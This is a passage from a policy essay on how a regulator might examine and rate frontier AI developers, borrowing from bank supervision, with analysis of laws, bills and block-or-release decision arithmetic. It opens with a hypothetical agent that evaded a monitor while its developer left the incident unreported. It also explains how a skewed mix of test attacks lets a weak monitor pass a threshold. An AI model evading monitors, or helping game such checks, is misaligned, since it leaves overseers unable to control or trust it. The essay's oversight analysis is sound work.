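Suppose two examiners independently give a developer a 3, a 2 and a 2 on the first three components, but on management and candour one gives a 4 and the other a 2. When they compare notes, they trace the difference to an incident in the spring, when an agent evaded a monitor and the company did not report it. The stricter examiner treated this as concealment, while the other treated it as a monitoring fault that engineers had since repaired and did not count it against the managers. The authority can now decide which component unreported incidents belong under and add the case to its training files. If the examiners had discussed the company first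 and settled on a 3, the authority might never have noticed that its sheet was ambiguous.

Double rating takes a lot of staff time if both teams gather their own evidence. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took about 27 staff-weeks. If each team spent that long on every rating, 20 ratings a year would require roughly 24 full-time people. Having a second examiner rate the evidence the first team collected would take less time. This would still reveal differences in judgment, but it would miss anything the first team never asked for.

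Some numerical thresholds would fail quickly if added to such a sheet. Suppose a rule requires a monitor to catch 90% of planted attacks, and a company's monitor catches 99% of crude attacks and 60% of subtle ones. If half the attacks are of each kind, the monitor catches 79.5% and fails. If the company makes 80% of the attacks crude, the same monitor catches 91.2% and passes. This could happen without dishonesty, because crude attacks are easier to write. The sheet therefore has the examiner choose the attacks.

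A capability threshold would go out of date even if nobody gamed it. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the best public models would reach a trigger set at a 100-hour time horizon in about seven months. Every leading developer might soon cross it, so it would not help the authority decide which to examine first. The harm a 100-hour model could do and the safeguards around it would also have changed.

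Numerical rules about a company's own procedures should last longer than capability thresholds. An authority could require developers to log all their agents' activity or review every serious alert within two days, and neither requirement depends on how capable the models are. Companies can game these rules too, for instance by classifying fewer alerts as serious, but an examiner can catch that by reading a sample of the alerts classified as minor. The authority could let capability thresholds expire after perhaps six months, when examiners would have to justify the number again or drop it.

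## The standard a rating applies and what it can trigger

A grade from 1 to 5 means little until somebody decides how much risk each grade allows. Congress never set those limits for banks. An AI examiner would need them more urgently than a bank examiner does, because under several current proposals a finding that a model is dangerous could keep it off the market.

### Telling a failure from bad luck

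Tarullo observes that the law states supervisors' purpose so generally that critics can blame them, at least in part, for almost any bank failure. When a bank failed in the 1960s, its examiners might have missed the risks, seen them but lacked any remedy short of closing the bank, or done their job well and been unlucky. Nobody can tell bad luck from poor supervision without knowing how many failures the public was prepared to accept.

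Tarullo would take the missing standard from the existing capital and liquidity rules. Where no rule applies, he accepts that supervisors must set the standard themselves, preferably with guidance from senior officials. An AI examiner would nearly always have to work without an applicable rule.

Suppose examiners clear 200 models and one causes a disaster. If the public had accepted a 1% chance of disaster per model, two disasters would have been expected, and the examiners did well. If it had accepted one chance in 10,000, even one disaster would suggest that something went badly wrong.

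### What laws and companies call acceptable

Most frontier AI laws define how large a harm has to be, but not how probable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act had nearly the same definition. To apply the word "material", examiners have to choose their own probability threshold. One might choose 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100 without either misreading the law.

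Company policies have the same gap. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI defined "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's figures, and asked for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic never said what probability it meant by "very low". Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI each write their own criteria for accepting a risk.

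California came closer to a real standard in 2024. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, according to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's analysis of a later bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Judging whether a risk is unreasonable requires weighing the harm against the burden of preventing it. Courts do this in negligence cases, but usually after an accident, when they know what the harm was. Senate negotiators returned to a similar idea in September 2026 with a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

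A regulator can state a numerical limit on risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. A legislature could set a limit for AI, such as one chance in 10,000 a year of a catastrophe from any one developer. Nobody could measure compliance, just as nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing, but examiners could estimate the probability while the law set how much risk is acceptable. If one examiner estimated 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, they would clearly be disagreeing about the evidence.

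At present, an examiner could apply only procedural standards with any confidence, such as whether a company published a safety framework, followed it and reported its incidents. A company with a weak framework can meet all of these standards.

### From publication to a block

In early December 2026, US laws mostly provided for publication and penalties, while the bills in Congress went as far as blocking a release. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

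| Law or proposal | Who judges | Standard | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, then the attorney general | The law's reporting duties and the developer's own framework | Publication, incident reports, civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, then the state | Much the same | The same, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Also an independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Probably much the same | An audit finding |
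| EU AI Act | The developer, then the European Commission | Whether the model poses a "systemic risk" | Required safeguards, fines, restriction or recall |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Licensed private verifiers, then a federal regulator | No binding federal safety standard | A block on a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers, then a federal regulator | The conditions for federal approval | No release without approval |
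| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | Civil penalties, a block or an emergency halt |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves, then a federal court | Whether the government persuades the court that the model is dangerous | A court order |

SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish how they manage risk and to report severe incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify": it relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to check it. The main aim is to gather evidence for later policy. A judgment that a model is dangerous therefore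 leads to publicity and perhaps to a stricter law, but SB 53 itself gives officials no power to stop the model.

New York and Illinois followed California's approach and added to it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical incidents to New York within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, she announced that an office in the Department of Financial Services would assess large developers. That department already supervises the state's banks, so it may end up examining AI developers in a similar way. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, they will not catch commitments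 that are inadequate to begin with.

The European Commission already has powers that Congress is still debating. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An examiner's judgment could therefore lead to a recall in Europe, but only to publicity or a fine under California's laws.

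The White House has so far relied on pressure. In June, President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new models, and a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think the MONITOR Act would in effect make this approach law.

MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block models, but they differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. MONITOR requires approval before release, so an examiner who reports "we can't tell" would effectively block the model until it was approved. If a model can be released unless officials act to stop it, the same report would effectively clear it.

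Of the three, SAFE would give examiners the most information, because government evaluators inside companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. It is also the only one with a Republican backer. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

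MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers instead. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a separate blueprint, thinks government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. It also warns that requiring models to pass tests before release is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Private verification also needs a capable regulator. The July version of FRONTIER had an under secretary write the minimum requirements for verifiers and their assessments, but it created that position in a single line among the definitions, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

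Anthropic's draft would make blocking hardest. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or any evaluator. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the provisions that override state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

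Banking offers a reason to want remedies stronger than publication but milder than a block. Under the banking law of 1863, the federal supervisor's main sanction against a bank that broke the rules was to close it. Closure could leave a town without its source of credit, so the supervisor often did not use it. According to Tarullo, Congress responded in 1966 by letting agencies order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove the officials responsible, and it added fines in 1978. Today a bank with a poor rating must usually write a plan to fix the problem, and it may need approval before changing its directors or senior managers. If its composite rating is 3 or worse, it loses the "well managed" status that a bank needs to share an owner with an investment bank.

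SAFE comes closest to this for AI. CAISI could require a developer to keep humans in charge of research or to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. An examiner worried about a model but unsure of the danger would be more likely to recommend one of these steps than a ban. At the other extreme, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a separate proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies.

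### When a warning justifies a block

Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and examiners flag 80% of the dangerous ones and clear 90% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings are correct, or about 14%, and the examiners miss one dangerous model in five. Most warnings are wrong because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. If 20% of models were dangerous, 67% of the warnings from equally skilled examiners would be correct. The examination is still informative, because a model's chance of being dangerous rises from 2% to 14% if the examiners flag it and falls to about 0.45% (4/886) if they clear it.

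Whether 14% is enough to block a model depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model and B the loss from blocking a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected loss of p × L, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + L)

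In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed nearly the same test for negligence, in a case about a barge that broke loose. He wrote, in effect, that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the accident times the damage.

| Loss from releasing a dangerous model, compared with blocking a safe one | Block if the chance of danger exceeds | Flagged model (14%) | Cleared model (0.45%) |
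|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as large | 16.7% | Release | Release |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Block | Release |
| 100 times | 1.0% | Block | Release |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Block | Block |

The examiners' verdict changes the decision only if the loss from releasing a dangerous model is between about 6 and 220 times the loss from blocking a safe one. Below that range, officials should release even flagged models, and above it they should block even cleared ones. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could kill millions will therefore want much more accurate examiners before trusting a clearance, while someone who expects damage that people could contain and repair will want more accurate examiners before accepting a block.

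Ordering further tests requires much weaker evidence than blocking a model. Suppose wrongly blocking a model costs $2 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $10 billion, so officials should block a model only if the probability that it is dangerous is above 16.7%. A second round of tests costs $100 million per model, catches 90% of the dangerous models it tests and clears 95% of the safe ones. The authority could treat the 114 flagged models in three ways.

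| Response to the 114 warnings | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Block all of them | $196 billion |
| Release all of them | $160 billion |
| Test again, and block those that fail | About $37 billion |

The second round fails about 19 models, of which 14 are dangerous, so about 75% of the blocks are correct. The first round's warning was too weak to justify a block but easily strong enough to justify more testing. However, the second round also clears 1.6 dangerous models on average, so the share of dangerous models that escape a block rises from 20% to 28%. The share will be higher if both rounds miss the same models, so the second team should use different methods.

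Other facts can move the threshold. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, a block might prevent only half of the harm, which would raise the threshold in the last example from 16.7% to 28.6%. The threshold should usually be lower for open-weight models, because L is larger when nobody can withdraw the model.

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, partly because so few AI ratings can be compared with outcomes. The formula is still useful for checking a law. Anthropic's draft would require the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public (B). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market (L). A judge can't work out when to block a model from B alone.

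### Appeals and written reasons

Since 1994, US law has required the federal bank agencies to let banks appeal their ratings within the agency. *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (Julie Andersen Hill, 2015) shows that banks rarely do. A bank that appeals is asking an agency to overrule its own staff, and will probably face those staff again at the next examination.

The lack of a standard makes ratings hard to challenge in court. A judge can overturn a decision that breaks a rule, but if the law leaves the decision to the agency's discretion, the judge may have no rule to check it against. A federal court dismissed Builders Bank's challenge to its CAMELS rating on this ground. In 2017, an appeals court sent the case, *Builders Bank v. FDIC*, back without deciding how far judges may review ratings.

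Frontier developers have more money and better lawyers than most banks, so they would probably appeal more often. An examiner might then soften a finding to avoid a year of litigation. Delay would also matter more than in banking, because models' time horizons quadruple in about seven months at the current pace. By the time a developer won an appeal that took that long, its model could be uncompetitive. If the developer could release the model while it appealed, a correct finding would be upheld only after the model was already in use.

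As a compromise, officials could impose a short emergency block that expires unless they persuade a court to extend it. The sponsors of SAFE have proposed emergency authority, with due process, for cases of "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The court could check the facts closely but give some weight to the examiner's judgment of what they imply. A judge can find out whether a company miscounted its staff survey, but it is much less clear that a judge can estimate the chance of a rogue deployment better than examiners who spent months inside the company.

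A company can still reasonably worry about political abuse. Hashim, who is very critical of Anthropic's draft, thinks it reflects the fears of a company that a "capricious" administration has already targeted. An official who could block a model based on an unexplained rating could use that power to punish a company.

Written reasons make it easier to judge both appeals and abuse. To support a block, an examiner should name the threat scenario, the evidence, the estimated probability and the limit it exceeds, and say what evidence would change the conclusion. A reviewer could then correct a factual mistake without substituting a personal view of how much risk is acceptable. Writing reasons could delay an urgent block, but in an emergency an official could issue a short block first and explain it within days.

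### Secrecy and publication

Bank regulators keep ratings secret mainly because a bad one could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. They also argue that bankers speak more freely in private. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from judging the examiners. Since 1991, an inspector general has had to investigate every bank failure that causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. Tarullo notes that the resulting reports are mostly about small banks, because the government has usually rescued the big ones.

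Secrecy is not essential even in banking. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published stress test results for 19 large banks and announced that ten of them together needed $75 billion more capital. No run followed, probably in part because the government had promised to supply capital if investors would not. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010) that investors had largely guessed which banks would need capital but learned something from how much they needed.

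The best argument for keeping bank ratings secret mostly doesn't apply to AI developers, because they have no depositors. Published ratings would let customers and investors avoid careless companies, and would pressure companies even if the examiner had no legal power. They would also let outsiders compare ratings with later incidents. If the public hears only that examiners are satisfied, it has little reason to trust them more than it trusts the companies.

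Publication could make companies less candid, though. Anthropic admitted flaws in one of its own tests to METR, but a company that expected such an admission to become public might not make it. A legal right of access would help examiners obtain documents, but they would still depend on engineers to mention problems that nobody had written down.

Publishing grades also puts pressure on examiners to be lenient. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho, who ran the restaurant peer-review experiment, found inflated grades in some American cities, including San Diego, where nearly every restaurant got an A. An AI examiner who knows that a published 4 could reduce a company's value by billions has a reason to give the company a 3 instead.

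The security problem is easier to manage. A report that explains how to get past a company's safeguards helps attackers, so the authority can publish the grade and the general reason immediately and withhold the method until the company has fixed the flaw. A bad grade for protecting model weights is an exception, because thieves could learn from the grade alone where to look. The authority could delay publishing that grade, but only for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, so that the company could not postpone publication indefinitely by leaving the flaw in place.

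First warnings need similar care, because if only 14% of them are correct, publishing each one as a finding of danger would wrongly damage about six companies for every one that deserved it. Examiners could keep a first warning private during the second round of tests, then publish the result with the estimated probability. They would again need a fixed deadline, because the company may already be using the model internally during the tests.
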